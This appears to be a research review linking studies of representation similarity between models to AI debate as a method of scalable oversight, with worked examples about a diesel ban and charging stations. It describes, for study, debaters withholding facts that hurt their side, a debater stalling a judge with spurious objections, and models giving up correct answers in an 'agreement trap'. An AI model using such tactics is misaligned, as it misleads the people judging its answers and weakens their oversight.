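Similarity scores can rise with a model's size even when nothing else changes. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons for this. The first is width, which is how many numbers each representation contains. If two models turned each of 1,024 items into 1,024 unrelated random numbers, their score on CKA, a common similarity measure, would still be about 0.5. The effect is smaller in real models, whose numbers vary together. The second is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models offer 144 comparisons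 and two 48-layer models offer 2,304, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and repeated the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. They used a high percentile of the shuffled scores, typically the 95th, as the threshold *t*. A real score *s* then becomes

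max{0, (*s* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)}.

For example, a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, partly because random models would share only about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the distances between them, which they called the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

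But with only 1,024 items, a nearest neighbour may not be very near. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a car. In a small collection, the vision model and the language model may both choose the only other car. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When the researchers enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. They concluded that image and text models agree on broad categories but not on finer distinctions. They also found that the improvement with more capable language models levelled off for recent ones.

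Two AI advisers are usually both language models, so this result may have little bearing on them. Koepke and colleagues found that when both models learned from the same kind of data, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, because nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores distances. This measure counts the links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. This overlap also tended to rise with capability after correction.

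They then required the lengths of the shared links to match as well. A shared link counted as

exp(−|ln *d*₁ − ln *d*₂|/τ),

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are its lengths in the two models, after scaling, and a smaller τ is stricter. If the lengths are 0.50 and 0.55, the link counts as 0.91 when τ is 1 but only 0.00007 when τ is 0.01. Under stricter settings, similarity fell and the rise with capability flattened, for neighbours and trees alike.

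Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reanalysed all these results and found problems with each of the criticisms. A minimum spanning tree always links every item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that the vision and language models shared. The supposedly global measure therefore mostly repeats the local one. The fall that Koepke and colleagues found comes at least partly from a change of scale, because matching the ten nearest items out of 15 million is a much finer test than matching the ten nearest out of 1,024. When the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection, the overlap stays fairly stable.

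Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for depth can remove a real trend. For the first generation of LLaMA models, correcting the best match across layers changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend in language models kept its original direction after correction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

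One explanation for the conflicting results is that some studies use stricter tests than others. Two models that agree on every distance must also agree on every nearest neighbour, but the reverse isn't true, so a pair of models can pass a nearest-neighbour test and fail a distance test. How much a claim of convergence tells us about AI advisers therefore depends on which test was used.

Even identical training data doesn't guarantee identical distances. Shi and colleagues prove that in a linear autoencoder, a simple network, the training procedure determines whether repeated runs produce the same distances, though several of their other predictions failed in full-sized networks. *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) instead assumes that models trained on the same text have identical representation subspaces.

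Others accept the convergence or question what it means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for it as already overwhelming, although it notes that different measures give inconsistent results. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, partly because of what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal pattern appears whenever a model reads about charging stations, but also whenever it reads about petrol stations. The pattern could stand for charging stations and sometimes appear in error, or it could stand for any place where drivers refuel, and finding the same pattern in a second model would not settle which.

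### When different internal models can share concepts

The experiments measure how similar particular models are. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be certain that its concepts translate into another's, however different their internal models are. Each agent in their theory explains its observations with a *latent variable*, something it doesn't observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas.

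Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, watch 1,000 flips of a biased coin and then another 1,000. Alice's latent variable, Λ, is the coin's chance of landing heads. It meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- *Mediation*: for anyone who knows the chance of heads, the first batch of flips gives no further information about the second. In symbols, *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ)*P*(*X*₂ | Λ), where *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the two batches.
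- *Redundancy*: either batch alone is enough to work out the chance of heads. In symbols, Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Bob may describe the coin differently, for instance by its shape and where its weight lies. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if he makes the same predictions as Alice about the flips and his variable also satisfies mediation, then his variable determines hers, so someone who knew Bob's description of the coin could calculate the chance of heads.

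In the proof, redundancy means that each batch reveals the chance of heads, so the two batches share that information. Mediation means that Bob's variable must account for everything they share, so it must contain the chance of heads too.

No weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob can use either batch as his variable, because once he knows every flip in it, he can't learn anything more from it about the other. Alice's variable therefore has to be a function of each batch alone, which is the redundancy condition.

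The theorem also tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell work through an example where one agent tracks only whether most flips in a batch land heads. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, knowing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the other batch, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. The reverse doesn't hold, because knowing that most flips were heads doesn't reveal whether the chance of heads is 60% or 90%. An agent that tracks the bias can therefore understand the other agent's concept, even though the other agent can't understand the concept of bias from the majority alone.

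The theorem applies to AI advisers only if they make the same predictions about the observations in question and each has a variable that explains everything the observations have in common. A natural latent must also exist, which isn't always the case. For example, a fact recorded on a single web page fails the redundancy condition, because no other page reveals it. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, so someone still has to find it.

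Advisers can also share a concept but disagree about the facts. Alice and Bob could both think in terms of the chance of heads but estimate it differently after seeing different flips. They would then make different predictions, and the theorem would no longer apply. The same is true if one adviser expects to find 50 charging stations and another expects 500. The theorem derives shared concepts from agreement about observations, so we can't use it to infer agreement about facts from shared concepts.

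### From similar representations to shared facts

Models A and B gave the same answers to the four claims about vaccines and diesel engines, although their nearest-neighbour overlap was 0 and their CKA was 0.08. Conversely, two models can have the same representations and disagree about the facts. Suppose a third model encodes the claims exactly as model A does, but classifies a claim as true when its second number is negative. It would match model A perfectly on all three similarity measures but disagree with it about every claim, because the two models differ only in the last step, which turns a representation into an answer.

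Something similar may happen in real models. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 16 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang interpret this to mean that models encode questions similarly but produce answers differently.

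They also compared CKA with the answers themselves.

| Answers from the two models | CKA |
|---|---|
| Same answer | 0.906 |
| Different answers | 0.951 |
| Both right | 0.897 |
| Both wrong | 0.959 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.935 |

CKA scores were lower when the models gave the same answer, but we would expect them to be higher if similar representations meant shared facts. This isn't good evidence that similar representations make models disagree, because the scores aren't corrected for the width of the representations. Models of this size use more than a thousand numbers to represent each problem, and there were at most 800 problems to compare. This would inflate CKA for both same-answer and different-answer problems, and more so for whichever set was smaller.

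In a control from the same study, untrained models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Models can therefore score high without having learned any facts, and much of the measured similarity may come from the models' design or from the measure itself.

The comparison of hard and easy problems is less vulnerable to differences in sample size because it used 201 hard problems and 224 easy ones. CKA was 0.897 on the problems that few models solved and 0.830 on those that most solved, and nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard problems. The difference was larger in models without post-training, so post-training probably did not cause it. In mathematics, the pattern reversed. Usama and Chang suggest that on hard problems the models spread their attention widely across the text and end up with similar but uninformative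 representations. If so, two advisers could encode a difficult question alike because neither has found the relevant fact.

Models can also share information without using it. Usama and Chang trained a classifier to predict from one model's representations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing this information from the representations changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of the models' answers, depending on the test. Finding the same fact in two advisers through a learned mapping would therefore not show that both rely on it.

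Real networks can also behave alike when their internal representations differ. Koepke and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that found this, one by Smith and colleagues and one by Kumar and colleagues. Low similarity between two advisers' representations is therefore weak evidence that they accept different facts.

Asking both advisers about each premise is more direct than comparing how they encode it. Examining an adviser's representations may still be useful when its answers are unreliable, for example because a rule stops it from discussing a disputed border. Researchers could look for internal signs that it distinguishes true claims about the border from false ones, then alter those signs and check whether its answers to related questions change. If they don't, the adviser may encode the distinction without relying on it.

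## What shared or differing knowledge does to a debate

Debaters who share a mistake, such as an outdated count of charging stations, have no reason to challenge it. Much of the theory of debate leaves out this problem because it assumes that debaters know the same true facts.

### What debate theory assumes about knowledge

Young points to a remark by Irving and colleagues that it is easy to make two debaters equally capable, because both can use the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The remark was about ability, but two debaters with the same weights also enter the debate with the same knowledge and the same mistakes, unless they read different documents beforehand.

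Kovařík and Carey assume that both debaters see the true state of the world. In their simplest model, a *feature debate*, the world is a list of features, such as whether a city's power grid can supply more charging stations. In each round, each debater truthfully reveals one feature, and the judge correctly updates their beliefs.

Suppose a diesel ban will work if and only if drivers have enough charging stations, the grid can supply them and artisans can get grants. All three conditions hold, but the judge independently gives each a 50% chance, and so starts with a 12.5% chance that the ban will work. In three rounds, the debater who supports the ban can reveal all three facts, making the judge certain that it will work. Kovařík and Carey prove more generally that if the answer depends on at most *N* features, *N* rounds are enough for optimal debaters to lead the judge to the truth, because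 either debater can reveal everything relevant without the other's help.

In two rounds, the supporter could reveal only two of the facts, which would leave the judge at 50%. The judge would also stop at 50% if neither debater knew about the grid, however many rounds they had.

Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of the analysis because an opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check it, so lying wouldn't help a debater. That holds only if the opponent knows the truth. If both debaters wrongly believe that the grid is too weak, the one who opposes the ban will say so sincerely and the other won't object. The judge can check only one feature per debate, and nobody has given the judge a reason to check this one.

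It also matters which debater knows a fact. Kovařík and Carey study debates in which every argument is an independent piece of evidence. The judge's final log-odds (the logarithm of the odds in favour of the answer) are the starting log-odds plus the strengths of the arguments for the answer, minus the strengths of those against it. Suppose the judge starts undecided, at 0, the supporter has arguments of strengths 2 and 1, and the opponent has arguments of strengths 1.5 and 0.5. The log-odds end at 3 − 2 = 1, a probability of 73%. If the supporter doesn't know its strongest argument, they end at 1 − 2 = −1, or 27%. The opponent would never mention that argument even if it knew it, so in a purely competitive debate like this, a fact reaches the judge only if the debater it helps knows it.

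*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reviews several experiments that gave both debaters the same text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let debaters read a source text that the judge couldn't see. Debate led to more accurate judgments than *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that such debates also help weaker models acting as judges. But Kenton and colleagues found that when debaters have no information advantage over the judge, debate doesn't consistently beat asking the judge directly.

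When both debaters have the same text, each can check the other's quotations. If the question is about what the text says, both can safely rely on it, because the text determines the right answer. If a council gives both debaters its own report on charging stations and asks them about the stations themselves, relying on the report is less safe because it may be wrong.

### How much a second debater could add

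Young asks how much two models working together can improve on the best answer either could reach alone. Young represents possible answers as points in a space with many dimensions, and a model's knowledge as a *subspace* containing all the directions the model can represent. The ideal answer is a direction *w* of length 1. A model's best score alone is the length of the part of *w* that lies inside its subspace.

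Suppose the ideal answer about the diesel ban has a component of 0.6 for transport, 0.6 for public health and 0.53 for the city's finances. The squares of these numbers add up to 1. One debater knows only about transport and the other only about health, so each scores 0.6 alone. Young assumes that a debate gives access to both debaters' subspaces and every combination of them. By Pythagoras's theorem, the two debaters together score √(0.6² + 0.6²) = 0.85. The score is below 1 because neither knows about the city's finances.

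The general result works in the same way. Let *K* be the better model's score alone, and let η be the length of the part of *w* that only the other model can supply. The two parts are at right angles, so the pooled score is √(*K*² + η²), and the gain from debate is

√(*K*² + η²) − *K*.

With *K* = 0.6, the gain depends on η as follows.

| η | Pooled score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.608 | 0.008 |
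| 0.2 | 0.632 | 0.032 |
| 0.6 | 0.849 | 0.249 |

When η is small, the gain is about η²/(2*K*), so doubling η from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly quadruples it. When η is much larger than *K*, the gain is close to η. The change between these two patterns is smooth, although Young calls it a phase transition.

If both models learned from the same text, Young treats their subspaces as identical. Then η is 0, and debate can't produce a better answer than one model could by checking its own work against the same standard.

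Young also relates the gain to the angle θ between the two subspaces. In a symmetrical case, where every pair of matching directions is θ apart and the ideal answer leans equally towards both, η = *K* tan(θ/2). Because θ is at most 90 degrees and tan 45° is 1, η never exceeds *K* in this case. The gain therefore never exceeds (√2 − 1)*K*, or about 0.41*K*, although Young states that it grows without bound as θ approaches 90 degrees. For *K* = 0.6, the limit is the 0.249 in the last row of the table. No pair of models can gain more than 1 − *K*, because the ideal answer scores 1.

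Outside the symmetrical case, a small angle between two models doesn't guarantee a small gain from debate. Suppose one model can represent only the direction due east, the other only the direction one degree north of east, and the ideal answer points due north. Alone, they score 0 and 0.02. But combining two different directions is enough to reach any point on a flat map, so the pooled score is 1 and the gain is 0.98. It is hard to believe that two nearly identical models that score so low alone could reach a perfect answer by debating, which is a reason to doubt the assumption that debate can use every combination of the debaters' knowledge.

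### When the debaters need to combine what they know

Young distinguishes three cases. In the *shared* case, neither model has relevant knowledge that the other lacks, and the gain is zero. In the *one-sided* case, only one model has relevant private knowledge. In the *compositional* case, a good answer requires private knowledge from both.

Young says that debate has an advantage in the one-sided case, where only one debater has private knowledge. This doesn't follow from the paper's own measure, which compares the two models' pooled score with the better model's score alone. In the holiday debate, suppose that only Bob knows about expedited passports and that Alice knows nothing relevant that Bob doesn't. Bob can then answer as well alone as with Alice. Young's example of this case doesn't fit it, because both models have private knowledge, and each scores 0.71 alone and 1 with the other.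 Debate may still be useful when one debater knows everything the other does and more, because the traveller may not know which one that is.

In the compositional case, the council might need a site for charging stations. One model has information about which sites have enough electricity, and the other has information about where the law allows construction. A site that fails either condition is worthless. Young represents this by making the score the smaller of two components, so each model scores 0 alone. Together they can score more if one proposes sites with enough electricity and the other picks out the legal ones.

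Debaters who want to win may not cooperate. In Young's model of this problem, each debater either contributes its knowledge to a joint answer or argues only for its own position. Suppose the answer scores 1 if both contribute, 0.6 if neither does and 0.2 if only one does. Each debater receives the answer's score, plus a bonus if it argues only for its own position. The second debater sees the first's choice before making its own.

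| Bonus | Second debater's best reply to a contribution | First debater's choice | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | contribute (1 against 0.5) | contribute (1 against 0.9) | 1 |
| 0.5 | contribute (1 against 0.7) | hold back (1.1 against 1) | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | hold back (1.1 against 1) | hold back (1.5 against 0.2) | 0.6 |

The joint answer fails once the bonus exceeds 0.4, which is the score when both debaters contribute (1) minus the score when neither does (0.6). With a bonus of 0.5, the second debater would still cooperate if the first started, but the first has no reason to.

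Young's debaters share the reward for a good answer, but in Kovařík and Carey's debates one side's gain is the other's loss, so the debaters get no reward for a better joint answer. Competition can still bring out a fact that helps one side, which is why Bob mentions expedited passports. It is less suited to finding a site that neither debater could have identified alone.

### What the formula leaves out

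The formula depends most on the assumption that debaters pool their knowledge at equilibrium, when each plays its best strategy against the other. Young doesn't derive the pooled score from the moves of a debate. The theorem gives the value of pooling if it happens, so Young describes the result as a ceiling on the value of debate.

The theory also assumes that the judge recognises a better answer whenever one appears. A real judge may prefer the more fluent debater, or fail to see that a combined answer is better than either original. Linear scoring is another simplification, because it lets a strength in one area make up for a failure in another. The building-site example already needed a different rule. The angles make sense only if both models represent answers in a shared space. Researchers would first have to align the representations of different models, and the angles would then depend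 partly on the alignment method. Young considers the assumption of a shared space most natural for models fine-tuned from the same base.

The theory also has no way to represent a false belief. A subspace records which directions a model can represent, such as the number of charging stations in a city, but not which number the model believes. If one debater believes there are 50 stations and the other believes there are 500, their subspaces can be identical, in which case the formula gives a gain of zero. Yet this debate could help the council, because the contradiction would give it a reason to count the stations. If both debaters wrongly believe there are 50, the gain is also zero, so the formula can't distinguish a disagreement that might expose an error from an error that both debaters share.

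### Two copies of one model before a judge

Debates between copies of the same model can nevertheless help people assess claims. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had two copies of GPT-4o argue for and against 121 factual claims about COVID-19. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. They gave an answer, questioned the debaters over three rounds and answered again. In the consultancy sessions, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after, from 448 sessions of each kind.

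| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 56.0 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Judges ended up more accurate after debate than after consultancy, though for sceptical judges the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.2).

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found a similar benefit in October 2026. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Across all the experiments, 507 people took part. Debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028), while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve than the consultancy judges.

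Models gained less as judges. When the researchers gave them no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.068). Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers suggest that debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and most of these models already knew the answers. That doesn't explain why some became less accurate. The researchers suggest that Sonnet may be too close in ability to the debaters to benefit, and that the small models may be too weak to evaluate the arguments.

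The results with human judges are consistent with Young's claim that debate between identical models adds nothing. Young compares a debate with the best answer that one model could give. These experiments compare a judge's decisions after a debate with the same judge's decisions before it, or with those of a judge whose only adviser argues for the wrong side half the time. A second copy of a model adds no new information, but the two copies' arguments can help a person learn information the model already has.

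The experiments differed in the evidence the debaters received. Rahman and colleagues supplied reference sources and asked for citations. The Opus debaters had no source text, so they shared only what both copies had learned in training. In both experiments, the debaters had to argue opposite sides of the main statement. The Opus debaters also had to stay consistent with a broader view. In a debate about American policy in the 1970s, for example, one side argued that the government had restricted an existing market for supersonic flights. The other argued that the policy had concerned only exploratory research, and had to stay consistent with the view that supersonic aircraft never existed.

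A mistake that both debaters share could still go unchallenged if it falls outside the point they were assigned to dispute. If Opus has the wrong date for a law, both copies are likely to use it. A judge in the COVID-19 study could have asked about a doubtful premise, but the judge is usually the participant least likely to notice one.

The consultancy sessions suggest how persuasive a falsehood can be when no one argues against it. In 140 of them, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49.3% of these judges kept the right answer. In the debates, where an opponent argued against the same kind of false case, between 80% and 88% of initially correct judges kept it, depending on how confident they were at the start. A premise that both debaters accept also goes unchallenged, but the comparison is only suggestive because the consultants spent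 three rounds on the false claim, whereas a shared premise may get one sentence.

### Debaters that start with different answers

Young's theory suggests that debate should do better when the debaters know different things. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested two pairs of models, each from two developers, on 620 graduate-level and expert-level questions. They kept only questions on which the two models disagreed and one of them was right, so on every question one debater had an answer that the other lacked. They compared four ways of informing a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B:

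- *No help*: the judge answers alone.
- *Separate advice*: the judge reads what each model wrote independently.
- *Debate*: each model defends its original answer for up to five turns and can't change it.
- *Disagreement resolution*: the models look together for the *crux*, the premise or step that their disagreement depends on, and may adopt each other's answer.

The table gives the average percentage of correct final answers. The last row shows how often the more accurate model in each pair was right before any discussion.

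| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 19.2 | 19.9 |
| Separate advice | 59.3 | 54.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 |
| More accurate model alone | 64.4 | 64.9 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judges and tests. Debate averaged 49.2%, about what a judge would score by choosing between the two answers at random. If the debaters had pooled their knowledge and the judge had recognised the result, as Young's theory assumes, the judge could have been right every time. In practice, a judge who knew which model was stronger would have done better by always accepting the answer of Claude Sonnet 4 or Kimi K2. Only the pair of GLM and Kimi did better than its stronger member, by less than three points and only with disagreement resolution.

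Stronger judges benefited more from debate. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as debaters, disagreement resolution led by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but debate led by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Debate may therefore need both debaters with different knowledge and a judge who can follow the dispute.

Disagreement resolution has its own weakness, which Jiang and colleagues call the *agreement trap*. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy implies that about 40% of the discussions between GPT-4o and Claude, and about 30% of those between GLM and Kimi, ended in agreement on a wrong answer. In each of these, one model had started with the right answer and given it up, but a judge who saw only the final agreement would have seen no sign of this.

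The debaters shared no source except the question, and neither procedure would reveal a mistake that both made from the start. A crux is by definition something the two sides dispute, so it can't be a premise they both accept. The choice of questions also excludes the worst case, in which both models begin with the same wrong answer. The results therefore concern errors that one of the debaters could have corrected.

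### Making a debater attack what it believes

Assigning debaters opposite sides can produce a challenge to a claim they both believe, but a debater may argue less convincingly for a side it doesn't believe. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, five times each. They treated a model's most common answer as its belief, and dropped every question on which any model's answer changed when the question was reworded. Each pair of models then debated the remaining 145 questions from both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

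All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. But when GPT-5-chat compared arguments by the same model without information about that model's beliefs, it rated the arguments against those beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Models also tended to cite more evidence and attack their opponents more when they argued against their own position.

Debaters may be more persuasive when defending their own beliefs partly because the judge shares those beliefs. For a given question, Haiku, the judge, chose the same position in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, whichever models were debating. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's own beliefs mattered. If Haiku holds the same views as the debaters, a debater who defends its own belief is usually defending the judge's as well. Separating the effect of the debater's belief from that of the judge's would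 require measuring Haiku's beliefs.

The debaters shared the description of each dilemma but no other evidence. The study suggests that a model can make a detailed case against its own view. It can't show whether a model doing so would expose a factual error, because the scenarios mostly supply their own facts and the questions have no agreed answers.

### Finding premises that neither debater challenges

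Both sides of the diesel debate accept that charging stations are scarce, since the debater defending the ban replies only that the city can build more.

Whether a mistake about the shortage matters depends on the council's values. Suppose a councillor puts economic viability first, followed by infrastructure, the environment and social fairness. For her, the need to avoid extra spending defeats the plan to build stations, so the shortage stands and defeats the ban. The objection about artisans doesn't defeat the ban, because she ranks the environment above fairness. If a count found plenty of stations, she would support the ban, but the two councillors from the original example would not change their minds. A council with limited time should therefore first check the premises that both sides use and that would change its own decision if they were false.

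Outside evidence is the most direct way to check debaters' claims, since it doesn't depend on either debater noticing a problem. The experiments with hidden source texts are some evidence that documents make debates more useful. Rahman and colleagues' debates also support this, but their consultants had sources too, so the advantage of debate over consultancy doesn't measure how much the sources helped.

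Outside evidence can expose a mistake that both debaters share only if it is independent of that mistake. Several web pages that agree may not be independent, because they may have copied one source. Debaters have no reason to look up a number that neither disputes, so the judge or a separate checker should choose what to verify. Researchers could test this by giving both debaters a report with one false figure and giving a checker an accurate record in half of the debates. They could then compare how often the judge discovers the error with and without the accurate record.

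Some other checks on a debate, such as reversing the order in which the debaters speak, would miss the wrong count if both debaters accepted it. Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the order because a large change in the result is a sign that the debate isn't tracking the truth. When Carro and colleagues let the second debater see the first one's argument in each round, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairs of models.

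Another remedy is to choose debaters from different developers. In the earlier example of two models that are each 80% accurate, the second gives a different answer on 14 of the first model's 20 mistakes, so it could object to those 14. An exact copy would probably object to few or none. The six shared mistakes would remain, and accurate models from different companies often have more mistakes in common.

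Each extra debater is likely to add less than the one before. In Young's formula, if the best model scores 0.6 and each new debater contributes 0.5 that the others lack, the second debater raises the score by 0.18 and the third by 0.15. Young suggests that models fine-tuned for different specialities, such as medicine and law, are a natural choice because their knowledge differs where it matters. But Jiang and colleagues' debates suggest that different knowledge may be of little use to a weak judge.

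A debater arguing against the ban may know that the city has plenty of stations but not mention it, because the fact weakens its case. A second debate with the sides swapped would give it a reason to mention the fact. This doubles the number of debates and still can't reveal a fact that neither debater knows.

A third model could instead be assigned only to attack whatever the two debaters agree on. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that it could write a clear objection even to a premise it accepted. But without better information, many of its objections would be wrong, and each would take time to answer. Kovařík and Carey show that a debater can exploit this by raising unlikely problems, each of which takes its opponent a round to explain away, until the judge runs out of patience. The third model would be more useful if it had to cite a source the judge could check.

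Variety among the judges may help too, especially as model judges tend to favour debaters that resemble them. In the October 2026 study, researchers told some model judges to start with a true general belief about the topic and others with a false one, then had panels of seven discuss each debate. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels drawn from five different models. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. The judges in the mixed panels also played people of different backgrounds, so the improvement may not have come from the mix of models. Every panel also contained judges with opposite beliefs, but if a whole panel shared the debaters' mistake, no judge would point it out.
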